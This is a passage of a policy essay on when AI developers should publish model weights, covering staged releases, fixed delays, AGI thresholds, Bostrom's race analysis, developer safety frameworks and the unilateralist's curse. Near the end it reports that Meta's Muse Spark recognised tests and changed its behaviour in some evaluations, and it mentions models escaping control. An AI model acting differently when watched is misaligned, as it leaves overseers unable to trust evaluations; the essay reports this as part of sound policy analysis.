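The best-known early case of staged release is GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a much smaller version. It published two larger versions over the following months and the full model in November.

OpenAI staged that release by model size, which let it look for misuse of each version before publishing a stronger one. In August 2026 Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 by type of user, giving selected partners the complete model first and the public the weights last. Z.AI's method lets defenders practise with the model that attackers will later have, but it does not show how the public will misuse the model.

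Z.AI had set out to improve the model's hacking skills. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company let it practise finding flaws in controlled environments. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Even so, Z.AI wrote on the download page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

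Z.AI announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, and wider access followed in steps. Z.AI also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. It published the weights before the end of the month. The download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, plus 37 compressed and 3 fine-tuned versions made by other people.

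Z.AI added three protections, according to Baptista and Chen: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is stored in the weights, so a downloaded copy comes without the other two. At the launch, Z.AI acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the published model, Axios reported.

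Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. He took the public explanation as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. Wagner has an interest in the matter, because Concordia AI wrote its framework for open models with Z.AI. Still, the explanation makes it easier for others to ask what the two weeks achieved.

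*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for security work. Registration can protect people for as long as the company keeps the model closed. The protection that depended on Z.AI's control of GLM-5.3 ended after about two weeks, so any lasting benefit from the delay must have come from work that defenders completed in that time.

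### Whether defenders use the time

Defenders used Z.AI's models to find software flaws. On launch day, Z.AI opened a public register of flaws found with its models, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the register held 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects on 18 August, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. Clouditera, a security company, had submitted 56% of the total, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University had submitted another 325.

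The register already contained more than 2,400 findings when it opened, so defenders must have found nearly all of them before the announced delay began. The two weeks mainly gave people time to fix flaws. On 18 August, only 53 of the findings, about 2%, were public. The other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning the finder tells the software's maintainers about a flaw but keeps it secret from everyone else while they fix it.

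Two weeks is short compared with the time that maintainers may need to fix a flaw, and embargoes often last much longer. In an April post on Openwall (2026), which hosts mailing lists on software security, a member of one project said that it allows embargoes of up to 90 days. If maintainers had taken that long over a flaw reported on 14 August, they would have finished on 12 November, about eleven weeks after the weights became public. Some maintainers work faster, and some of the reports were probably older, so the register does not show how many of these flaws were still open when Z.AI published the weights.

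The April post also shows why finding more flaws does not automatically make software safer. It describes a project whose security processes were "bursting at the seams" under a flood of reports. The pressure was causing accidents that broke embargoes before fixes were ready, and some developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to get through them faster. The post argues for making reports public immediately so that more volunteers can help. That would get more people working on each fix, but it would also tell attackers about the flaw.

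In the worked example's terms, these maintainers' problem is *d*, the time the work takes. Giving them another powerful tool for finding flaws could make *d* longer. A developer that wants its delay to be useful should probably offer tested fixes and people to review them, as well as reports.

### A fixed delay behind the frontier

Another way to allow more time for defences is a rule that nobody opens a model until a set period after the first closed model with the same abilities appears. Toner says that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out, when pressed, to want a similar delay of a year or two for new capabilities.

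A fixed delay is simple because nobody has to judge whether the defences are ready, and everyone knows the deadline in advance. But the same period will be too long for some abilities and too short for others. In the worked example, a 12-month gap would give software companies twice the time they need but would leave people exposed to the biological threat for another year. It would also delay an improvement in translation for a year without making anyone safer. A separate period for each dangerous ability would be better, though harder to agree on.

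A fixed delay also requires someone to decide when the delay starts. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on AISI's short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on AISI's simulated network. A developer in a hurry would choose the second comparison to publish almost three months sooner, so the rule would have to name the tests in advance.

A company gains little by adopting such a rule alone. If it waits a year while other developers' open models are four months behind the frontier, the models it publishes will be eight months behind the best open ones. They will add almost no danger, but few people will have a reason to download them. If every developer kept to the rule, defenders would get the full year.

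### Release on a schedule

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, wants companies to open models more often and more predictably. The leading American AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats. In October 2026, the institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed requiring companies that use this safe harbour to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, each after it has passed an independent risk evaluation.

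The threats that worry the companies include theft and distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one's answers. The Manhattan Institute says Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts to distil American models and then published the resulting models. It also worries that Chinese open models have overtaken American ones. The Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for the American ones. The institute thinks this is partly because American companies publish open models too irregularly for businesses to plan around them.

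The exchange could either lengthen or shorten the time available to defenders. If the companies' cooperation made distillation harder, Chinese open models might take longer to catch up. But if the American companies published models stronger than the Chinese ones, they would shorten the lag themselves. The Institute acknowledges that the releases would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese models, be safe enough to publish and not threaten the companies' intellectual property. It believes a narrow range of models meets all three conditions.

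That range would be widest where a slightly better model adds little danger, as in ordinary office work. It might disappear in hacking, where any model that beat every Chinese one would give attackers something new. A company could then publish a version with strong general abilities but weak hacking skills, as far as it can separate the two.

With a schedule, defenders would know when to expect each release, which they don't under today's practice. But a schedule also creates pressure to publish on time, so the evaluators would need the power to stop a release. A company would need to keep its legal protection when one of its models failed an evaluation, because otherwise it would have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The evaluators would also have to examine the defences as well as the model, since testing the model alone would produce the same result no matter how many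 hospitals had fixed their software since the last test.

### Who judges that the defences are ready

Z.AI decided for itself when GLM-5.3 was ready. According to Tse and colleagues, it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. A developer can meet these conditions on its own, even if no hospital or software company has fixed any weaknesses in its systems. Seger and colleagues had a different condition in mind when they wrote that models might become safe to open as society grew more resilient.

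Developers are badly placed to judge society's resilience. They know what their model can do but not how many companies have installed a particular fix. Software maintainers, hospitals and DNA suppliers know more about their own defences. But if a body of these defenders had to approve each release, it might never approve one, because people would blame it for an attack that followed its approval and hardly notice the benefits lost through delay.

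A developer could reduce both problems by publishing a few measurable conditions before the waiting period starts. For a hacking model, it might promise to wait until maintainers have fixed 90% of the critical flaws the model found, or until a final date, whichever comes first. An outside body could check the count. The 90% threshold would be a judgement about acceptable risk, but the developer would have made it in public, before it knew how inconvenient the wait would be. For a model that could cause a pandemic, a final date would be a mistake, because it would let the developer publish the model even if the defences had failed.

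### Whether one developer's delay makes a difference

When the lag is only a few months, a developer may doubt that delaying its own release protects anyone. The figures for GLM-5.3 suggest that the protection depends on the skill in question. On CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. Kimi K3, which anyone could already download, scored 80.0%, and even GLM-5.2 scored 77.2%. An attacker who only wanted to find flaws therefore lost very little by waiting two weeks for GLM-5.3.

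GLM-5.3 was better than Kimi K3 at exploiting flaws, however, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against Kimi K3's 32.2%. On ExploitGym, a similar test, noze reports that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks in two hours each, against 29 for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3* reports only 36 for Kimi K3. All these figures come from Z.AI's own tests. If they are roughly right, no other open model in the comparison offered attackers as much help, so the delay did keep that help from them. Z.AI could then probably have waited longer than two weeks before a rival made the delay pointless.

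A delay therefore helps most when the developer is ahead of every other open model in the dangerous skill, and very little when it is behind. This conflicts with the developer's commercial interest, because the lead that makes waiting useful is also what it would most like to advertise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, which gives it a reason to warn against open ones, but the danger he describes is greatest for the releases where a delay can help.

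One developer's delay also protects people for longer if others hold back too. Later in 2026, Alibaba announced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive hacking skills. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of such technology, so they are not evidence that Z.AI's example persuaded anyone. But they show that rivals' release dates can change, so a developer deciding whether to wait should not treat the current lag as fixed.

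## AGI as the point at which opening should stop

A developer that delays a release still intends to publish the weights, but some people think developers should eventually stop publishing their strongest models. AGI is an obvious point at which to stop. On that view, there is a last model that should be opened before AGI, and somebody has to recognise it before the next one is released. Others would keep opening models up to AGI and beyond, or would stop when a model poses a particular danger, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

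### Opening models all the way

In 2015, around the time he helped found OpenAI, Elon Musk gave a short version of the case for never stopping. He said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no individual or small group could have an AI "superpower". The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) as one of the motives behind OpenAI.

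Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argues in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no other system could then check theirs. He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, an AI far better than any human lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he reasons, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to secure their systems.

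This is an argument for broad access, which is not quite the same as publishing weights. Meta could deliver most of what he promises, such as free personal assistants for billions of people, by running the models on its own computers. That would leave Meta in control, so it would do less for the balance of power he wants. Even so, he commits Meta only to "some" open models.

His argument also depends on defenders being stronger than attackers. He expects the police and the military to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes more advanced models. He also wants laboratories to give the government early copies of models still in training. So he relies partly on an unequal distribution of AI to keep people safe.

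Biology is the hardest case for Zuckerberg's argument. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024, he said that someone with a weaker AI would have less success hacking into a system protected by a stronger one. Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen if biological weapons did not work like that. "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg replied. In the 2026 essay, he points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear. By then, a developer could change its strategy only for models it had not yet released.

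### Opening models until a threshold

Zuckerberg has been more cautious about Meta's own releases than in his general argument. In 2024 he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", but also said Meta might reconsider if capabilities changed significantly, as Nolan recalled in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (2025). He told Patel that Meta would decide whether it could open each model after watching how it behaved and looking at what outside researchers found. He was optimistic that Meta could keep opening its models for the foreseeable future.

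By July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta stopped opening models for a time, then released the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Muse Glimmer can run on a personal computer, so its release is weak evidence of what Meta would do with its strongest model.

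Patel also asked whether Meta would open a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, supposing it was totally safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg answered. He explained that Meta shares its server designs but not Instagram's code, and that the calculation would get trickier if a model became the product itself. Meta therefore had a commercial threshold as well as a safety one, and neither depended on AGI. If Meta closes a model, outsiders cannot tell which threshold it crossed.

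### Becoming less open as AGI approaches

*Should AI Be Open?*, a December 2015 essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, imagines two scientists. Dr Good discovers the basic principles of AI and publishes them, but holds off building a superintelligence until she has done the safety work. Dr Amoral downloads what she published and runs it on his supercomputer. The essay concludes that openness risks letting the most careless person in the world set the pace of AI development.

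The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and others in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the company's name as a promise that everyone would benefit from AI once it was built, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup", according to Fortune (2024). Musk later sued OpenAI, partly because it had become closed. OpenAI then published the exchange and said he had understood that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI".

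OpenAI has broadly done what Sutskever described. In 2019 it published GPT-2 in full, after some hesitation, and in 2025 it opened gpt-oss while keeping stronger models closed. This also suits OpenAI commercially, because it earns its money from closed models. But Sutskever wrote his email before OpenAI had anything to sell, so profit is probably not the whole explanation.

People who worried about AI safety did not all agree with him. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement among them that summer and thought many people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

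### Bostrom on the final stage of the race

Bostrom asked how openness would affect the control problem and the political problem. The control problem is how to design an advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such an AI to use it for the common good. He mostly used "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and research findings, rather than weights.

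His main worry was that openness would tighten the race to build superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data can put one ahead. Suppose a control method needs six months of work that cannot begin until the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead must either skip it or fall behind someone who might skip it. Open-weight models are now about four months behind the best closed ones, so even the leading developer could not stop for six months without losing its lead, unless the open models improve mainly by imitating its own.

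A close race also makes it hard to accept a safe system that performs worse. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer well ahead of the others could use it without being overtaken while looking for something better.

More competitors also make it more likely that at least one is reckless. For illustration, suppose each developer independently has a 90% chance of waiting until its safety work is done. The chance that all of them wait is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten.

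Openness also has safety advantages. Bostrom thought developers could fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on the latter. Outsiders might correct that bias, and might care more about safety because they have less to gain from being first. Developers also have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques good almost without qualification, and a developer can share such techniques without publishing a model. Outside researchers can learn more from weights than from a paper, but structured access would meet many of their needs.

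#### Who would end up in control

Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI, but he was less sure who would gain. If everyone has the algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, which favours rich companies and governments. But openness could also help a small team if only one insight is missing, because the team could add it to everyone else's published work and build advanced AI first. He also feared a world with many independent powers if some future technology made attack much easier than defence, since one of them would probably use it eventually.

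Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, which is the central hope of Zuckerberg's essay. AIs built from the same published design may all have the same flaw. Even if they compete, humans may not benefit. He noted that competition among many humans did little for the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. Shared flaws are probably a bigger problem with open weights than with open code, because every modified copy starts from the same finished model. Zuckerberg answers that several laboratories should build models with different values. That would help, but the laboratories could do it without publishing weights.

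Bostrom called his conclusions tentative. He expected more openness to do good in the short term. But if the main concern is preventing a permanent catastrophe for humanity, he thought a closer race was an important drawback for the control problem and probably bad on balance for the political problem too.

### Starting open and closing later

Most of these drawbacks arise near the final stage of AI development, so Bostrom considered a project that starts open and closes at the right time. Anything the project published long before that stage would have spread by then anyway.

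This suggests a rough way to find the last model a developer could open without making the race closer in its final stage. If rivals would match a model in four months without help, publishing it a year before the final stage would not change their position by then, but publishing it two months before would give them a model they would not otherwise have. A short lag between the developer and its rivals therefore supports opening models until quite late. But the calculation covers only the race, not misuse, and the lag is short partly because other developers keep publishing.

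Nobody knows when the final stage will begin. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a poll of 138 researchers at a workshop that year. Some thought AGI was a year or two away, while 37% expected it to take more than 20 years. If a developer keeps opening its models until the timing is clear, it may by then have released one it should have withheld.

Planning to stop opening models at AGI also makes a developer harder to trust. People who favour openness as protection against monopoly want to be sure that they will share in AGI. As Bostrom points out, a developer that can close whenever it likes cannot give them that assurance, however open it is today. Sutskever's promise that everyone would benefit from AI depends on the company keeping its word after it has closed.

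### Which AGI?

A rule that opening stops at AGI needs a test for AGI, and definitions of AGI differ enough to move the stopping point by years. All but one of the definitions below come from Feng and colleagues. The other comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts whose questions needed a single definition.

| Who uses the definition | What the AI must be able to do |
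|---|---|
| Mark Gubrud, 1997 | Work in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence |
| Oriol Vinyals, an AI researcher | Do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do |
| Morris and colleagues, for "Competent AGI" | Match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car and do well on difficult cognitive tests |
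| The 2025 expert survey | Do scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists |

Feng and colleagues divide AGI into three levels: embryonic, superhuman and ultimate. They placed the systems of 2024 on the lowest level. A developer that counted embryonic AGI as AGI would have had to stop opening models in 2024, while one that used the Metaculus definition could continue until a robot built the model car.

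The computer scientist Yejin Choi told the same workshop that nobody will be able to define or measure AGI clearly, any more than human intelligence, but that researchers can still study it, as they study language. That is reasonable for research, but a release rule tied to AGI requires a yes-or-no answer. Choi also guessed at a 30% chance that, within three years, about 30% of people would consider some language-only AI close enough to AGI. Even then, most people would disagree, and a developer that wanted to publish its model could side with them.

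Another difficulty is deciding who bears the burden of proof. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) argues that researchers should assume a system is not AGI until strong tests show otherwise, and that whoever claims AGI must provide the evidence. This is good scientific practice, and a scientist who wrongly rejects a claim of AGI can correct the mistake later. As a release rule it would be dangerous, because developers would publish every model whose status was uncertain and could not take back one that turned out to be AGI.

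### Dangerous abilities may come first

Even an agreed definition of AGI would not mark the point at which models become dangerous, because AI systems do not acquire abilities in the order people do. Choi described current models as incredibly smart and shockingly stupid at the same time, since they can produce excellent images and then fail to pick out the one that meets a simple requirement. A model could therefore give expert help with a virus while lacking the common sense that most definitions of AGI require. In 2025, OpenAI's modified gpt-oss, which hardly anyone would call AGI, already beat its expert baseline on one set of questions about biological threats.

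Stopping at AGI could also be too early. A model that matches the median skilled adult on most tasks might be no more help than a textbook with the few tasks that matter for making a weapon. Stopping there would deprive people of a very useful open model while giving them little protection, at least against weapons.

### A model can cross the line after release

Other people keep improving an open model after its developer publishes it. Z.AI more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, to 54.4%, by training the same base model further. Under a rule allowing developers to open any model that scored below 50%, GLM-5.2 would have passed easily, but its base model would have exceeded the limit within about two months. Z.AI had skills and equipment that most outsiders lack, but a well-funded group could attempt something similar with the published weights.

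A worst-case evaluation can partly anticipate how much outsiders could improve a model at a narrow skill. Gains in general ability are much harder to anticipate, because outsiders may add memory, tools and reasoning methods that do not exist at the time of the test. Under a rule to open everything short of AGI, opening would therefore have to stop some unknown distance before AGI.

### A model that can do AI research

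An AI's skill at AI research affects how quickly every other ability arrives. In 2024 Zuckerberg thought runaway improvement was not particularly likely, because chips and energy would limit it. He takes the possibility more seriously in his 2026 essay, where he suggests that an AI working on its own efficiency might in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If a laboratory with 1% of the world's computing power were alone in making that gain, it would have slightly more effective capacity than everyone else combined.

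On his reasoning, that is a case for opening such a model. If everyone got the same improvement, the laboratory's share would fall back to 1%. But the other shares would also return to their earlier levels, so the companies with the largest data centres would still have most of the capacity. Open weights would prevent a sudden takeover by one laboratory without giving ordinary people much more power relative to those companies.

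Meanwhile, every developer, including the most careless, would have a much better research assistant. New hacking or biological abilities would arrive sooner, and defenders would have less time to prepare for each. Defenders could use the model too, but it would not make vaccine trials or the replacement of old hospital equipment a hundred times faster. If one laboratory were about to pull ahead of all the others, its rivals and governments might still want it to share the model. They could ask it to share with several laboratories under agreed conditions, which would limit its lead without giving the model to Dr Amoral.

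### AGI or specific thresholds

Thresholds for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, avoid most of these problems. Testers can measure roughly whether a model has crossed one, and a developer that stops there can say what harm it is trying to prevent. There should also be a threshold for the ability to do AI research. If AGI means expert performance at nearly everything, a model will probably cross several of these thresholds before it reaches AGI, and a rule about AGI will come too late to add much.

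If developers judged each danger separately, they would stop opening models at a different point for each one, rather than stopping all releases before AGI. A developer could stop opening models that set a new record in hacking and still publish better translation models, as long as it could keep the two abilities separate. It could also keep publishing small models after someone had built AGI.

Specific thresholds cover only dangers somebody has thought of. A very general model might combine ordinary skills in a harmful way that no test covers, or escape human control by a route nobody expected. General ability is therefore useful as a second threshold. If a model scored below a set level on a named group of tests, its developer could open it unless the evidence showed a particular danger. Above that level, the developer would have to make a convincing case that the model was safe to open.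 Nobody would need to agree that the model was AGI, but people would still have to choose the tests and the level in advance, and replace the tests as they became too easy.

Feng and colleagues want people to weigh the benefits and dangers of opening powerful systems now, because "it will be too late to do so once we reach AGI". They say the big questions are when to decide and who should decide, but they answer neither. They found that researchers generally support open models but worry about keeping them safe as AGI approaches, and they suggest that other parts of society may have to help set policy. They also mention an experiment in which language models voted on whether developers should open language models, and all except Claude 3 voted in favour. The votes are poor evidence about the right policy, since a model's answer depends on how its developer trained it. But Feng and colleagues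 take the experiment as a warning that AI will become harder to regulate as it plays a larger part in people's decisions. Anyone meant to be able to stop a release needs that power before the model is finished, because the developer can publish the weights as soon as training ends.

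## Developers as deciders

Whoever holds a model's weights can publish them, so the company that trained a model normally decides whether to open it. At least twelve developers have published safety policies that cover such decisions. They wrote the policies themselves, run most of the tests and can change the rules.

### What the policies require, and who signs off

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its Frontier AI Framework, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta staff record early on how they expect to release a model, and an open release is one of the options. They then test a version without safeguards and assign it one of three risk levels.

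| Risk level | What the model could do | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Could not contribute substantially to any of Meta's catastrophe scenarios | Release it |
| High | Could contribute substantially to one if released | Release it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Could contribute substantially while still in development, or would uniquely enable a scenario in a way Meta cannot mitigate in the planned release | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable, and release it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |

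The same levels apply to open and closed releases, but the safeguards have to suit the kind of release. For example, monitoring users would not help with an open one.

Two officials, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the level. They can then approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, who also runs the laboratory that builds the models. Meta's board oversees compliance, and an internal governance team periodically reviews risk management. Employees can report violations anonymously, but their reports go to the same two officials as well as the governance team. Outside experts may advise but have no vote.

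OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI applied this framework to gpt-oss and added the worst-case tests described earlier. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that this might set a precedent for testing open models before release, but noted that the process was voluntary and had no external oversight.

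The Chinese developer Z.AI, which wrote its framework for open models with Concordia AI, also decides for itself whether a model is ready to publish, as it did with GLM-5.3. By April 2026, DeepSeek had disclosed almost nothing about the attackers it plans for, so it is hard for outsiders to check its decisions even against its own standards.

### Meta's change of course

Meta's decisions since 2023 show how much freedom these policies leave. In February 2023 it gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone posted them online. Meta released Llama 2 for general download that July and kept releasing the weights of its main models through Llama 4.

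Meta issued its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and opened Llama 4 two months later. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against the framework, which did not require one. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise some of its benchmark scores. Those benchmarks measured how useful the model was rather than how dangerous, but outsiders depend on Meta for both kinds of result.

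In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in a new family, and kept it closed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated almost three weeks after the launch, rated the model high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta reduced the rating to moderate by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting persistent misuse and monitoring users' behaviour over time. The testers did not try malicious fine-tuning, because they assumed users would not have the weights.

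The moderate rating therefore applied only to the closed service, because Meta could not have relied on the monitoring or the refusals after releasing the model openly. On Meta's own evidence, Muse Spark was not suitable for open release in its current form.

Some evidence in the report also favours opening the model. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on difficult steps in carrying out an attack. On chemical threats, Muse Spark scored 66.7 and the best open model scored 53.3. On biological threats, Muse Spark scored 50.0 and the best open model 56.3, while both scored 92.0 on operational execution. So people could already download a model that did slightly better than Muse Spark on Meta's biology test.

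That comparison matters less because Meta's framework has it judge marginal risk by whether someone could cause the same harm "without access to general-purpose AI", not by what existing open models already allow.

Meta then changed direction quickly. On 5 August 2026 it launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model, without mentioning open source. On 10 August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI* reports that Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights and a permissive licence. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* argues that a reversal within a working week "looks like a response to something, rather than a strategy decision". *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September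 and would not say whether it would open that model too.

On 15 October Meta published the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company says that it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's framework. Meta put detailed results in a separate document and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

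A late report is more harmful for an open release than for a closed one, because Meta cannot withdraw an open model if an outside scientist then finds a serious error. Under its framework, Meta must update the report promptly when it opens a closed model, but it does not have to publish the update before it releases the weights.

Meta's announcement does not mention any tests after hostile fine-tuning either, so readers cannot tell from it how long the effects of the extra safety training would last under such fine-tuning.

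Meta has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. It could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model posed a high risk of chemical and biological misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Muse Spark had received much the same assessment in April, before Meta opened a version of it. Wang has cited security and performance to explain Meta's approach, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

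Commercial considerations also affect what Meta opens and on what terms. Companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement before they can sell access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. This stops large cloud companies from freely using Meta's own model to compete with it.

### The unilateralist's curse

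Even if every developer were honest and careful, leaving each to decide alone would lead to too many harmful releases. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

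The scientist may have had good intentions, but everyone's estimate of the benefits and dangers contains some error, and a single person with a favourable enough estimate can publish. The most optimistic member of the group therefore decides for everyone. In a larger group, the most optimistic member is likely to be further from the truth.

Suppose five developers have equivalent models that would do more harm than good if published. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. If the five voted and followed the majority, a model would be published only if at least three made the same mistake, which has about a 0.9% chance of happening.

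Requiring everyone's agreement would make a harmful release even less likely, but it would also block many beneficial ones. Suppose each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial model harmful.

| Rule for five developers | A harmful model is published | A beneficial model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four must agree | 0.05% | 8% |
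| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

With ten developers, giving each one a veto would block 65% of beneficial releases. The best rule depends on how much worse it is to publish a harmful model than to block a beneficial one. If half the models under consideration are harmful, a simple majority of the five developers works best when publishing a harmful model is up to nine times as bad. Above that, four of the five should have to agree. Requiring all five to agree is best only when it is more than 729 times as bad, which might be true of a model that could help cause a pandemic, but not of most models.

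Each developer can treat the others' restraint as evidence, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend, even though developers do not vote on one another's releases. Suppose one of the five thinks its model is safe but learns that the other four have judged equivalent models harmful. If it has no reason to think itself a better judge, the chance that it is right is about 1 in 730.

A developer would seldom know what other developers had concluded about a model's risks, because a company that keeps a model closed may consider it dangerous or may simply earn more by selling access. Developers that explain why they held a model back therefore help their competitors as well as the public. If they explain only the models they release, other developers learn little from their decisions not to release.

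### Whether developers make the same mistakes

The 41% figure holds only if developers make their mistakes independently, and they probably do not. They read the same research, hire from one another and use many of the same tests. Meta's report on Muse Spark, for example, includes several public tests of biological and hacking knowledge that other developers also use. If one of those tests misses a dangerous skill, every developer that relies on it may miss the skill too.

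If all five developers always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be 10%, the same as with one developer. A majority vote would not reduce it, since they would all vote the same way. Suppose instead that they make the same mistakes half the time and judge independently the other half. The chance that at least one publishes a harmful model is then about 25%, and requiring a majority vote reduces the chance of a harmful release to about 5%. Voting still helps, but much less than the original figures suggest. To get more benefit from it, developers would need to include people in the vote who use different tests and have different incentives.

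Developers also differ in how careful they are. If four of them each have a 10% chance of error and the fifth has a 50% chance, the chance of a harmful release rises to 67% when they judge independently. Even if the four careful developers never made an error, the chance would still be 50%.

The curse also requires several developers to have models with the same dangerous ability. While just one company has such a model, only its judgement matters. As others catch up, more companies can make the same irreversible mistake. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a developer's wise decision to keep its model closed may soon work only if several others decide the same.

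### What developers know, and whose losses they count

Developers have a good claim to make these decisions because they know their models better than anyone else. Meta could test a version of Muse Spark without the safety training that the public version received. It also gave early versions to a small percentage of its users and assessed those versions before the full launch.

Private tests can also sometimes be more reliable. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being evaluated more often than any other model it had studied. Meta found that the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% from internal ones. Meta also found evidence that this changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. Outsiders who used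 only public tests might therefore get a less accurate picture than Meta did. This is a reason to give them better access to models and private tests, but the developer would still have knowledge that nobody else could quickly acquire.

A developer also bears part of the harm from a bad decision. If criminals use its model in a serious attack, it may face lawsuits, lose customers and attract stricter regulation, but it will usually bear only a small part of the total harm.

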